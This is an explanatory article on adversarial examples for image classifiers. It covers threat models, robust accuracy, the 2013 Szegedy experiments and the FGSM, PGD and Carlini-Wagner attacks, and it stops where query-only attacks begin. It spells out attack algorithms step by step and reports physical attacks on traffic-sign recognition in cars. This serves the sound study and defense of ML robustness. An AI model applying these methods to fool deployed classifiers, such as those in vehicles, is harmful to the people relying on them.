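# Adversarial examples and why accurate image classifiers are not robust

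## What adversarial examples are and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input altered, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it even though its true label hasn't changed. Researchers have studied these inputs most closely in image classifiers, where the change can be too small for a person to see. RobustBench is a public leaderboard of image classifiers. The bottom entry in its table for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, is a network trained only for accuracy. It labels 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly, but 0.0% when an attacker may shift every colour value by up to about 3% of its range.

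### How a classifier reads an image

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, for brightness, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store each number as an integer from 0 to 255, and researchers divide it by 255 so that it lies between 0 and 1. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels becomes a vector x with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 entries, or a point in 3,072-dimensional space.

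The classifier is a function from such points to labels. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write its computation in two steps. The layers of the network first produce the logits z, one score per class. A formula called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The classifier's answer, C(x), is the class with the highest logit and therefore the highest probability. If the logits for cat, dog and frog are 3, 1 and 0, the softmax gives probabilities of roughly 84%, 11% and 4%, and the answer is cat.

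The loss is a number that measures how badly the output fits the true label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class. It is 0.17 if the picture shows a cat and 2.17 if it shows a dog. The gradient of the loss is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each of the network's internal weights changes. The training program uses this gradient to move the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many images. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the image. This gradient is a list of 3,072 rates, one per colour value, and it shows which small changes would raise the loss fastest.

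Most of the experiments use one of three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten equally large classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. ImageNet has about a million photographs at much higher resolution, in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10 is used most, because its images are real photographs but small enough for a laboratory to train and attack many networks without much computation.

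### What counts as a small change

Write δ for the perturbation, the difference between the altered image and the original, so that the attacker submits x + δ. A norm condenses all the entries of δ into one size, and ε is the largest size that the rules permit. Two norms dominate the field:

L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|)

The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original image and the altered one. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a limit on it allows every pixel value to change by up to that limit.

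On CIFAR-10 the customary L-infinity limit is ε = 8/255, which lets each stored value go up or down by 8 of its 255 steps. If all 3,072 values move by the full amount, the L2 size of the change is

√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74

and no perturbation within the limit can be longer than that. The usual L2 limit for the same images is 0.5, so this change would exceed it more than three times over. Yet an attacker with 0.5 to spend in L2 may put all of it into one colour value and move that value by half its range, about sixteen times what the L-infinity limit permits. Neither rule contains the other. A robustness figure without its norm and its ε therefore means very little.

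*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, took these limits from earlier work and used 4/255 for ImageNet. The limits should be small enough that no permitted change alters what the image shows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, stresses that this is a modelling assumption, because the set of points within ε is a threat model and not a complete theory of what people see as similar.

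A threat model states what an attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also includes the attacker's goal, which may be to get any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack), such as having a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign. The paper argues that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker with no limits could simply replace the picture. It also argues that an attack meant to refute a claim must stay within the defender's threat model. If a defender claims robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, a larger L2 change does not refute that claim.

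In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or attacks a substitute model and hopes the result transfers to the target. Carlini and colleagues justify assuming white-box access with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about its design is public. A defense that holds against an attacker who knows everything also holds against one who knows less, but a defense that holds against the second does not necessarily hold against the first.

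### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Take N test images x₁ to x_N with true labels y₁ to y_N. Let correct(x, y) equal 1 when C(x) = y, and 0 otherwise. Then

clean accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ correct(xᵢ, yᵢ)

robust accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of correct(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

The minimum makes the second test strict. An image counts as correct only if the classifier is right at xᵢ and at every other point within ε of it.

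Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the allowed perturbations include δ = 0, which leaves the image unchanged. An image that the classifier gets wrong without any change therefore also fails the robust test. *A Fundamental Accuracy--Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (2024) uses the same fact in terms of error, where any model's risk under attack is at least its ordinary risk.

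High clean accuracy does not guarantee high robust accuracy. Suppose each picture consists of only two values. The first is 0 for cats and 1 for dogs, and the second is 0.49 for cats and 0.51 for dogs. One classifier uses only the first value and another uses only the second, each with a threshold of 0.5, so both have a clean accuracy of 100%. Now suppose an attacker can make L-infinity changes of up to 0.02, meaning that each value can change by at most that much. The first classifier's robust accuracy is 100%, because a change of 0.02 cannot move 0 or 1 past 0.5. The second classifier's robust accuracy is 0%, because the attacker can turn 0.49 into 0.51 and 0.51 into 0.49, even though the first value still shows which animal is in the picture.

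Clean accuracy sets an upper limit on robust accuracy but guarantees no minimum. Carlini and colleagues call adversarial robustness a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance", which is fair apart from this upper limit. Whether the more accurate networks that people actually build also tend to be more robust is an empirical question that the definitions leave open. The definitions also allow some odd rankings. A program that answers "cat" to every CIFAR-10 image is right 10% of the time, and since no perturbation can change its answer, its robust accuracy is also 10%, higher than that of the network with 94.78% clean accuracy.

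### Why an attack gives only an upper estimate

Measuring clean accuracy takes one run of the network on each test image. Robust accuracy is harder to measure because each image has far more permitted perturbations than any computer could check one by one. Croce and colleagues note that calculating it exactly is NP-hard under the usual norm limits, even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method stays practical as the problem grows.

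Random sampling does not help much either. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A test with a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. The ordinary network from the leaderboard handles natural damage to images much better than deliberate attacks. It still labels 73.46% of images correctly on RobustBench's common corruptions, which imitate natural damage, averaged over types and severities. Adversarial perturbations reduce its accuracy to 0.0%, even though people can hardly see them and can easily see the corruptions.

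Evaluators run an attack, usually one that follows the gradient, to search for a perturbation δ within the limit that produces a wrong label. If the attack finds one, that proves the classifier is not robust on that image. If it finds none, either none exists or the attack was too weak, and the evaluator cannot tell which. The share of images that survive the attack is therefore equal to the true robust accuracy or higher. Any error makes the defense look more robust than it is, which is a problem because defenders mostly compute this number themselves.

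Attacks give an upper limit on a network's robust accuracy, and mathematical proofs can give a lower limit. Certified robustness is a proof that no perturbation below a given size changes the prediction on a given image, and the lower limit is the share of images that are correctly labelled and have such a proof. One small network in the RobustBench table has proofs for 32.24% of images and still labels 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. Croce and colleagues warn that certificates usually fall well short of the true figure, especially for networks that weren't trained for certification. The ordinary network needs no proof because its upper limit is already 0.0%.

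### Whether tiny changes are the right test

An obvious objection to these norms is that real attackers need not keep pixel changes small. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need an image indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen to get past a copyright filter, and viewers will tolerate the result. A spammer composes an image from scratch, so there is no original to match. The norms also match human perception poorly. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but, for most photographs, a large one in any of these norms.

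Road signs are the best-known case. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in shapes meant to look like graffiti. They had full access to the classifier, which they had built themselves and which was 91% accurate on its test set. The classifier labeled the altered sign "Speed Limit 45" in 100% of the photographs taken from fixed positions and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from video shot in a moving car. It classified the unaltered sign correctly every time. The stickers are plainly visible, so the attack falls outside the usual rules that limit attackers to small changes. Gilmer and colleagues discussed these signs and added that a person who wants cars to miss a stop sign could cover it with a bag or knock it down without knowing anything about machine learning.

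Later tests on cars support some of this doubt. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. One likely reason is that many cars keep a detected sign in memory until they pass it, so an attacker must keep the sign hidden for the whole approach. Making a false sign appear is easier, since one success is enough. Consistent with this, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a preprint, reports 97% success in making commercial cars display false signs, though from only ten passes per scenario.

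Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-change threat model is highly limited and matches real threats imperfectly, but argue that a model which fails this test will almost certainly fail a more realistic one. The reasoning is the same as for δ = 0. If an attacker gains new options and keeps the old ones, the minimum in the formula is taken over a larger set, so robust accuracy can only stay the same or fall. The claim needs the word "almost" because a real attacker sometimes loses options as well. Eykholt and colleagues point out that a camera may not register a very faint perturbation on a physical sign, so an attacker using stickers cannot make every change that is possible in the image file. Even so, failing the small-change test shows that the classifier has not learned to treat nearly identical images alike.

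Passing the test shows much less, because a defense that withstands small changes can still fail on other kinds. Gilmer and colleagues took the best MNIST defense of the day, which had held up against L-infinity changes of up to 0.3, and altered only the background around each digit, visibly and without limit. The digits stayed legible, but the defense's accuracy fell to 0%. They also recall that the researchers who introduced the norm limit, including their co-author Ian Goodfellow, meant it as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to harder ones. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still describe the toy problem as largely unsolved.

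## The 2013 experiments of Szegedy and colleagues

Before 2013, researchers generally expected a network that labels new photographs well to give the same label when a photograph changes very slightly. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) traces this expectation to a common argument about deep networks. Two views of the same object can differ greatly pixel by pixel, and researchers hoped that a deep network would recognise both, even if its training set contained nothing close to the second. A network that generalises that far should also correctly classify images very close to a training image x. That is, for a small enough radius ε, it should give the correct class a high probability at every x + r with ‖r‖ < ε.

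This claim is sound for pictures, since an imperceptible change does not normally turn a car into something else. Any correctly labelled image that doesn't sit exactly on the border between two classes also has some radius around it within which the label stays correct. For the networks in the paper, that radius was too small to include every change that people cannot see.

### Evading classifiers before 2013

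The idea of searching for the smallest change that fools a classifier predates these experiments and comes from computer security. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who knows how it works. The spammer looks for the "minimum cost camouflage", the smallest alteration that gets a message past the filter. In one experiment, the spammer could add up to 20 words per message and picked those the filter associated most strongly with legitimate mail. This raised the number of spam messages the filter missed from 94 of 481 to all 481. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that assuming perfect knowledge of the filter is unrealistic and studied how an attacker could reverse-engineer a filter.

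These were attacks on linear classifiers, which add up a fixed weight for each word. Some security researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would hold up better. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, quotes a 2013 study of malicious PDF files in which the most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of the files past a nonlinear classifier. The researchers credited the nonlinearity. But their attack was suited to linear classifiers, so its failure was weak evidence about what a better attack could do.

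A better attack appeared the same year in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), a 2013 paper that was posted online four years later. The attack followed the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the input, and stayed within a fixed distance of the starting point. On PDFs it could only add keywords, since removing them can corrupt the file, yet five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear classifier. It could evade nonlinear classifiers too. Neural networks at first looked much harder to fool, because their score was nearly flat far from the decision boundary (the border between the regions that a classifier assigns to different classes), so the gradient there was too small to guide the attack. An extra term that pulled the altered file towards typical legitimate files let the attack make progress again.

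In the same paper, a classifier labeled an altered handwritten 3 as a 7, though the changes to the image are easy to see. Biggio and Roli later described these digits as the first MNIST adversarial examples against nonlinear learners, but the paper's digit classifier was linear.

Szegedy and colleagues cite none of this work, and they had a different aim. According to Biggio and Roli, the group wanted to interpret what deep networks had learned, and searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's answer, expecting the background or the shape of the object to change. The changes they found were almost invisible. The security researchers had already shown that an attacker can evade a classifier, but Szegedy and colleagues found that some of the best photograph classifiers of the time failed under changes that a person cannot see. They named such images "adversarial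 examples".

### How the attack looks for the smallest change

The attack starts from an image x with m pixel values and a wrong label l that the attacker has chosen. Szegedy and colleagues write r for the perturbation δ and look for the closest image that gets this label:

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to

1. f(x + r) = l
2. x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here f is the classifier, and the second condition keeps every pixel value in the valid range. The first condition is the awkward one. A label either flips or it doesn't, so short of success an optimizer cannot tell whether a step went in a useful direction. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced that condition with a penalty:

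minimize c·|r| + loss_f(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The loss is high while the network gives the label l a low probability, and it falls as that probability rises, so it measures progress long before the label flips. The constant c sets how heavily distortion is penalized. With a very large c, the optimizer leaves the image unchanged, while with a very small c it changes the image freely until the network is confident in the wrong label.

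For a given c, they ran box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimizer. It uses the current gradient with respect to the image and the gradients from its last few steps to estimate how the slope is changing, which lets it choose better steps than it could from the current gradient alone. The box constraint keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.

They then repeated this with other values of c. The paper describes the procedure as a search for the smallest c > 0 that produces the label l. In the formula as printed, however, a smaller c penalizes distortion less, so the closest image comes from the largest c that still produces l. The description fits if the constant multiplies the loss instead, which is how Tabacof and Valle (2015) set up the attack in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*. They began with a tiny constant, doubled it until the network gave the wrong label, and then repeatedly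 halved the interval between the largest constant that had failed and the smallest that had worked.

The penalty method would find the closest adversarial image exactly if the loss were convex. A deep network's loss can have many local minima, though, and the optimizer may stop at one that isn't the lowest. A closer adversarial example may therefore exist, so the distances in the paper are upper bounds on the true minimum, and the networks may be more fragile than those distances suggest.

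### Ostriches and missing cars

AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, labelled a set of photographs correctly. After Szegedy and colleagues altered the photographs, it labelled every one "ostrich", although the altered versions look the same as the originals. The researchers chose the images at random and did not select among the results. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508.

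They measure distortion as the root mean square change per pixel value:

distortion = √(Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / n)

where x′ is the altered image and n is the number of values. On a scale from 0 to 1, an average of 0.0065 is about 1.7 of the 255 steps in an image file.

QuocNet was a very different network, with about a billion weights learned from some 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small classifier on its last layer to tell whether a picture shows a car. Imperceptible changes again made the classifier miss cars it had recognised before. The attack succeeded on every image they tried, for all the networks they studied. Many of the altered images also fooled networks other than the one they were made for.

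### Accuracy and distance to the nearest error

Szegedy and colleagues reported their most detailed figures for six small MNIST classifiers. For each, they measured the average distortion needed to reduce accuracy on the training images to 0%. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so multiplying the distortion by √784 = 28 gives the L2 norm of the perturbation.

| Classifier | Test error | Average distortion | L2 norm (× 28) |
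|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.74 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.80 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.92 |
| Sigmoid network, 100 + 100 hidden units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.62 |
| Sigmoid network, 200 + 200 hidden units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.82 |
| Autoencoder with linear classifier on top | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.41 |

Weight decay penalises large weights during training. Szegedy and colleagues set it extremely high for the third classifier, which is linear, to see whether adversarial examples would still exist, and they did. But fooling this classifier, which gets one digit in five wrong, took more than twice the L2 distortion needed to fool the smaller sigmoid network, which gets about one in sixty wrong. The sigmoid network required an L2 change of 1.62, equivalent to turning two or three pixels from black to white. The linear classifier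 required the equivalent of about fifteen pixels.

The table does not show that accuracy causes fragility. The larger sigmoid network is slightly more accurate and slightly harder to fool than the smaller one, and the autoencoder is nearly as accurate as these two networks but needs clearly more distortion than either. The weakly penalised linear classifier makes over four times as many errors as the sigmoid networks and is about as easy to fool. These results show that test error alone does not determine how far away the nearest adversarial example lies, though six small models are not enough to establish a general tendency. Spam researchers had already noticed something similar to the effect of weight decay. Biggio and Roli recount that, before 2010, these researchers proposed linear filters with more evenly spread weights, so that a spammer would have to change more words.

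Robust accuracy at a limit ε depends on how many images have an adversarial example within ε, so it cannot be calculated from these average distances. Two networks with the same average can have very different robust accuracy if one has many images very close to the boundary and a few far away. Biggio and Roli argue that the smallest perturbation measures a network's sensitivity well, but that security testers should assume an attacker who uses the full perturbation allowed to produce the most confident error, and should report accuracy at several limits.

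### Why random noise does so little

Szegedy and colleagues also added Gaussian noise, a random change drawn independently for each pixel. Its standard deviation can be compared with the distortion measure above. At a standard deviation of 1, the digits were hardly readable, but 51% were classified correctly. The adversarial examples had a distortion of about 0.06 and were all misclassified. For the two sigmoid networks, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise at 0.3 caused error rates of 5% and 4.3%.

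Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, later explained the gap. Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance h. The shortest perturbation that reaches it has length h and is perpendicular to the boundary. A random perturbation in d-dimensional space has its length spread over d components, and only the perpendicular one changes the image's distance from the boundary. That component is typically about 1/√d of the total length, so a random perturbation has to be about √d times as long as the shortest one.

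For MNIST this factor is 28, so noise should start to cause misclassifications at a standard deviation of roughly 28 × 0.06 ≈ 1.7. The measured accuracy had already halved at 1. The estimate has the right order of magnitude, and real networks should fail somewhat sooner, since noise can push a digit towards any of nine wrong classes and some images lie closer to a boundary than the average. Fawzi and colleagues proved that the rule also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough, and deep networks in their experiments followed it closely. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows the same effect in cross-sections of the image space, where the boundary is far from the image along most pairs of random directions.

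An attacker can overcome this protection without searching the whole space. If the search is limited to a random m-dimensional subspace, the factor drops to √(d/m), so with one hundredth of the dimensions, the perturbation has to be only ten times as long as the best one. A network's resistance to random noise is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to an attacker who can search for a perturbation.

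### How far each layer can stretch a change

Szegedy and colleagues then looked inside AlexNet for the source of the instability. They calculated, for each layer k, a number Lₖ such that

‖φₖ(x) − φₖ(x + r)‖ ≤ Lₖ‖r‖

for every input x and every change r, where φₖ is the layer's output. A layer with Lₖ = 10 can lengthen a change at most tenfold. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then sets negative results to zero, the matrix's largest singular value, the most that it can stretch any vector, serves as Lₖ. Setting negative values to zero never increases the distance between two outputs, and neither does max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch.

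The bounds for AlexNet's five convolutional layers are 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and those for its three fully connected layers are 3.12, 4 and 4. Each layer acts on the output of the one before, so the bounds multiply. Their product is about 793,000, leaving aside the layers that normalise contrast. The architecture therefore does not prevent a tiny change in the image from causing a huge change in the logits.

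But these are upper bounds, and the true amplification may be far smaller. For example, suppose one layer stretches a change tenfold horizontally and shrinks it to a tenth vertically, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a bound of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave the length of every change the same. Szegedy and colleagues stress that large bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist, and they do not claim that the bounds explain why one perturbation fools several networks.

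Small bounds would be more informative because they can rule out adversarial examples. If the highest logit leads the next by 10, the vector of logits must move by at least 10/√2 ≈ 7.1 before the answer changes. With a total bound of 1, no perturbation with an L2 norm below 7.1 can change the answer. AlexNet's bound of 793,000 guarantees this only for norms below about 0.000009, which is far less than one step of a single colour value and too small to be useful. Szegedy and colleagues suggest adding a penalty on the layer bounds to the training loss, but do not test it. Their reasoning is an early form of certified robustness.

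### Whether adversarial examples lie in rare pockets

Szegedy and colleagues offered a possible explanation for why a network does so well on the test set even though virtually every test image has an adversarial example close to it. Adversarial examples might be extremely improbable yet dense, like the rational numbers. There is a rational number between any two real numbers, but a real number drawn at random is practically never rational. They also described low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds. They said they did not have a deep understanding of how often adversarial examples occur.

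The comparison cannot be literally right, because a network's logits change continuously with the image. If a wrong class has strictly the highest logit for one image, it also has the highest logit for all images close enough to that one. Every such adversarial example is therefore surrounded by a region of misclassified images. The open question was whether these regions are tiny and scattered or large and connected.

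In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, two of whom had worked on the 2013 experiments, rejected the idea that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets. They moved an MNIST image along a single direction derived from the gradient and recorded the logits at each distance. The network misclassified the image over long, unbroken stretches of this path, and almost any sufficiently large step in the right direction caused an error. They also pointed out that scattered pockets would make it hard to explain why different networks fail on the same images.

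Tabacof and Valle tested the idea by adding noise to adversarial images. If the pockets were small, a little noise should push an image out of one. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers and drew 100 random noise samples per image at each noise level. To push all the images out of the adversarial regions, they needed noise considerably stronger than the original adversarial perturbation. The regions around the original, correctly classified images were much more stable under noise than the adversarial regions.

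In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how many directions, all at right angles to one another, lead to an error. For a fully connected MNIST network they found 44 on average, and random mixtures of these directions fooled the network 99% of the time. For a convolutional network they found about 15, and the mixtures worked 80% of the time. Their perturbations had an L2 norm of 5, which is large, since a similar network failed at an average distance of 1.64. With a smaller limit they would have found fewer directions.

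The only part of the original picture that still holds is that random sampling rarely finds these regions. They need not be small or scattered for this to happen. For example, if a flat boundary is at a distance of 1.64 and a random perturbation has length 5 in 784 dimensions, the perturbation's component towards the boundary is typically 5/28 ≈ 0.18. That is about nine times too short to reach the boundary, even though everything on the far side is one solid region of errors.

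### The first attempt to train on adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues also tried to use the attack in training. Researchers at the time often trained image networks on randomly deformed copies of the training images, a method the group called inefficient because the copies are so alike. The group compared adversarial examples to hard negatives, the training cases a model gets most wrong, which computer-vision researchers were already selecting for extra training.

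Szegedy and colleagues trained an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, mixing a pool of adversarial examples into the training set and continually replacing a random part of the pool with new ones. The test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of this size with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout, a method that switches off random units during training. The error improved only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers and trained the layers above on the result. Perturbing the higher layers seemed to help more than perturbing the image.

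All of these figures are for unaltered test images. The paper does not report whether the trained network had become harder to fool, so the trial is evidence about accuracy on unaltered images, not robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the method was never shown to beat dropout on a leading benchmark, partly because generating each adversarial example with L-BFGS took so much computation that extensive experiments were difficult.

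## Finding perturbations with gradients

The L-BFGS attack of 2013 was slow because it solved a new optimization problem for every image. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a method that needs one gradient per image. The method came from their argument that adversarial examples exist because deep networks are too linear, rather than too nonlinear as researchers had suspected.

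### How small changes add up in a linear score

Suppose a classifier computes a single score,

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and answers "dog" if the score is positive and "cat" if it is negative. A perturbation δ changes the score by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. An L-infinity limit applies to each δᵢ separately, so to raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative:

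δ = ε · sign(w)

change in score = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n

where m is the average size of a weight. No permitted perturbation does better, since every term is already at its maximum.

With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, each input contributes only about 0.0003, but the total is

3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.96

If the attacker picks the signs at random, the contributions mostly cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift is ε · m · √n ≈ 0.017, about 55 times smaller. Fawzi and colleagues found the same square-root gap between random noise and the shortest perturbation.

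Goodfellow and colleagues compare the effect to "accidental steganography", because a linear model responds to a faint pattern that matches its weights even when the rest of the picture is far stronger. An ordinary image file discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the pixel range, so a classifier ought to ignore changes that small, but a linear classifier adds them up across all the pixels.

### The fast gradient sign method

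Deep networks are not linear, but many of their parts are close to it. A common unit, the ReLU, only sets negative numbers to zero, and designers choose such units because they make networks easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that the loss J would be nearly linear close to an image:

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + δ · ∇J(x)

The gradient now takes the place of the weights, so the worst perturbation is

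δ = ε · sign(∇J(x))

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It moves every colour value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The paper reports these results:

| Classifier | Data | ε | Error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

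A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. The changes to the digits are a quarter of the range from black to white, so they are visible, but people can still read the digits easily. The CIFAR-10 figure is for rescaled pixel values, so it can't be compared with limits such as 8/255.

The paper's best-known picture is an ImageNet photograph of a panda. Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed it with ε = 0.007, which changed the label it received from GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time. This ε is the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the pixel values.

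For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the exact worst permitted perturbation. One such model, trained to tell 3s from 7s, misclassified 1.6% of unaltered digits and 99% of digits altered with FGSM at ε = 0.25.

### Projected gradient descent

FGSM measures the slope of the loss only at the original image and uses it to jump straight to the edge of the permitted region. If the loss rises as a colour value increases by 3 on its 0–255 scale and falls after that, a single jump of 8 passes the peak and may land where the loss is lower than at the start. An attacker who takes small steps and measures the slope again after each one stays near the peak.

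Kurakin and colleagues had already repeated the gradient sign step in this way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added random starting points and studied the result closely as projected gradient descent, or PGD:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every colour value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, and move every value by a small amount α in the direction of its sign.
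3. Project: if a value is now more than ε from the original, move it back to the nearest permitted value, and keep it between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Restart from other random points. The image survives only if the classifier is right after every run.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇J(xᵗ)))

where Π is the projection. *Torchattacks* (2020), a library of attack code, lets the user set ε, α, the number of steps and whether to start at random. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255, so that a value can cross most of the permitted range of 16 steps.

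Carlini and Wagner compared single-step and multi-step gradient attacks on Inception v3, an ImageNet network with no special defense. When any wrong label counted as success, both attacks always succeeded with changes of about 0.004, or 1/255 of the pixel range. When the attacker had to produce a randomly chosen label, the single-step attack succeeded for 2% of images and the multi-step attack for 99%.

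The difference also matters for untargeted attacks once a network has some robustness. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks. It labelled 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points. On their MNIST network, accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under one 40-step run of PGD and 89.3% under twenty runs of 100 steps.

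PGD is not guaranteed to find the highest loss, because the loss can have many separate peaks. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images from each of the two datasets. The runs ended at clearly different points, but their final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. The group conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher peaks, but conceded that isolated ones might exist where such attacks rarely find them. Restarts still made a difference in their tests, where going from one 40-step run to twenty lowered MNIST accuracy by almost three percentage points. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

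### The Carlini and Wagner attack

PGD fixes the size of the perturbation and looks for the highest loss. The attack of Carlini and Wagner fixes the outcome, a target label t, and looks for the smallest perturbation, as the L-BFGS attack did. Its L2 version solves

minimize ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of zᵢ − zₜ, −κ )

where z are the logits of x′. With κ = 0, f is the target's shortfall behind the highest other logit. If the logits for cat, dog and frog are 3, 1 and 0 and the target is dog, f is 2. Once dog has caught up, f is 0 and only the size of the perturbation remains to be reduced. A positive κ requires the target to win by a margin, which produces more confident errors.

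Using logits rather than probabilities in the loss strongly affects the search. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit rises almost linearly on the way from an image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9. The softmax turns that line into an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. For a loss that follows the target's probability, they report an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A constant c large enough to move the search away from the original image is therefore about half a million times too large by the end, and the optimizer does little to keep the perturbation small.

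They tested seven loss functions on MNIST. For randomly chosen targets, three losses based directly on the probabilities produced the target label for only 44% to 55% of digits. Cross-entropy always succeeded, but its perturbations were about 25% larger than those from the logit loss above.

Carlini and Wagner keep pixel values between 0 and 1 by writing the altered image as ½(tanh(v) + 1) and searching over v, which can take any value. The tanh function lies between −1 and 1, so every v gives a valid image. They choose c by binary search, as Tabacof and Valle did for the L-BFGS attack. To compare loss functions, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 optimizer steps in each, which takes 200,000 gradients per image, compared with one for FGSM.

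The extra computation produced smaller perturbations. On Inception v3, the average L2 distance to the nearest wrong label was 0.32, against 0.91 for DeepFool, an earlier attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the closest boundary. Inception v3 reads 268,203 colour values per image, so a distance of 0.32 is a root mean square change of about a sixth of one step in 255. Colour values must be whole steps, so the attack has to round its result. If the rounded image no longer fools the network, a further search changes one value at a time until it does.

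Carlini and Wagner built the attack to test a defense that had made the usual loss gradients vanish, but their loss isn't always the better choice. When Mądry and colleagues ran 30 steps of PGD with it against their CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 46.8%, slightly higher than the 45.8% under 20 steps of ordinary PGD.

### Attacks that only send queries

All of these attacks compute gradients from the network's weights, which a commercial service does not publish. An attacker can still send images to the service and see the outputs.

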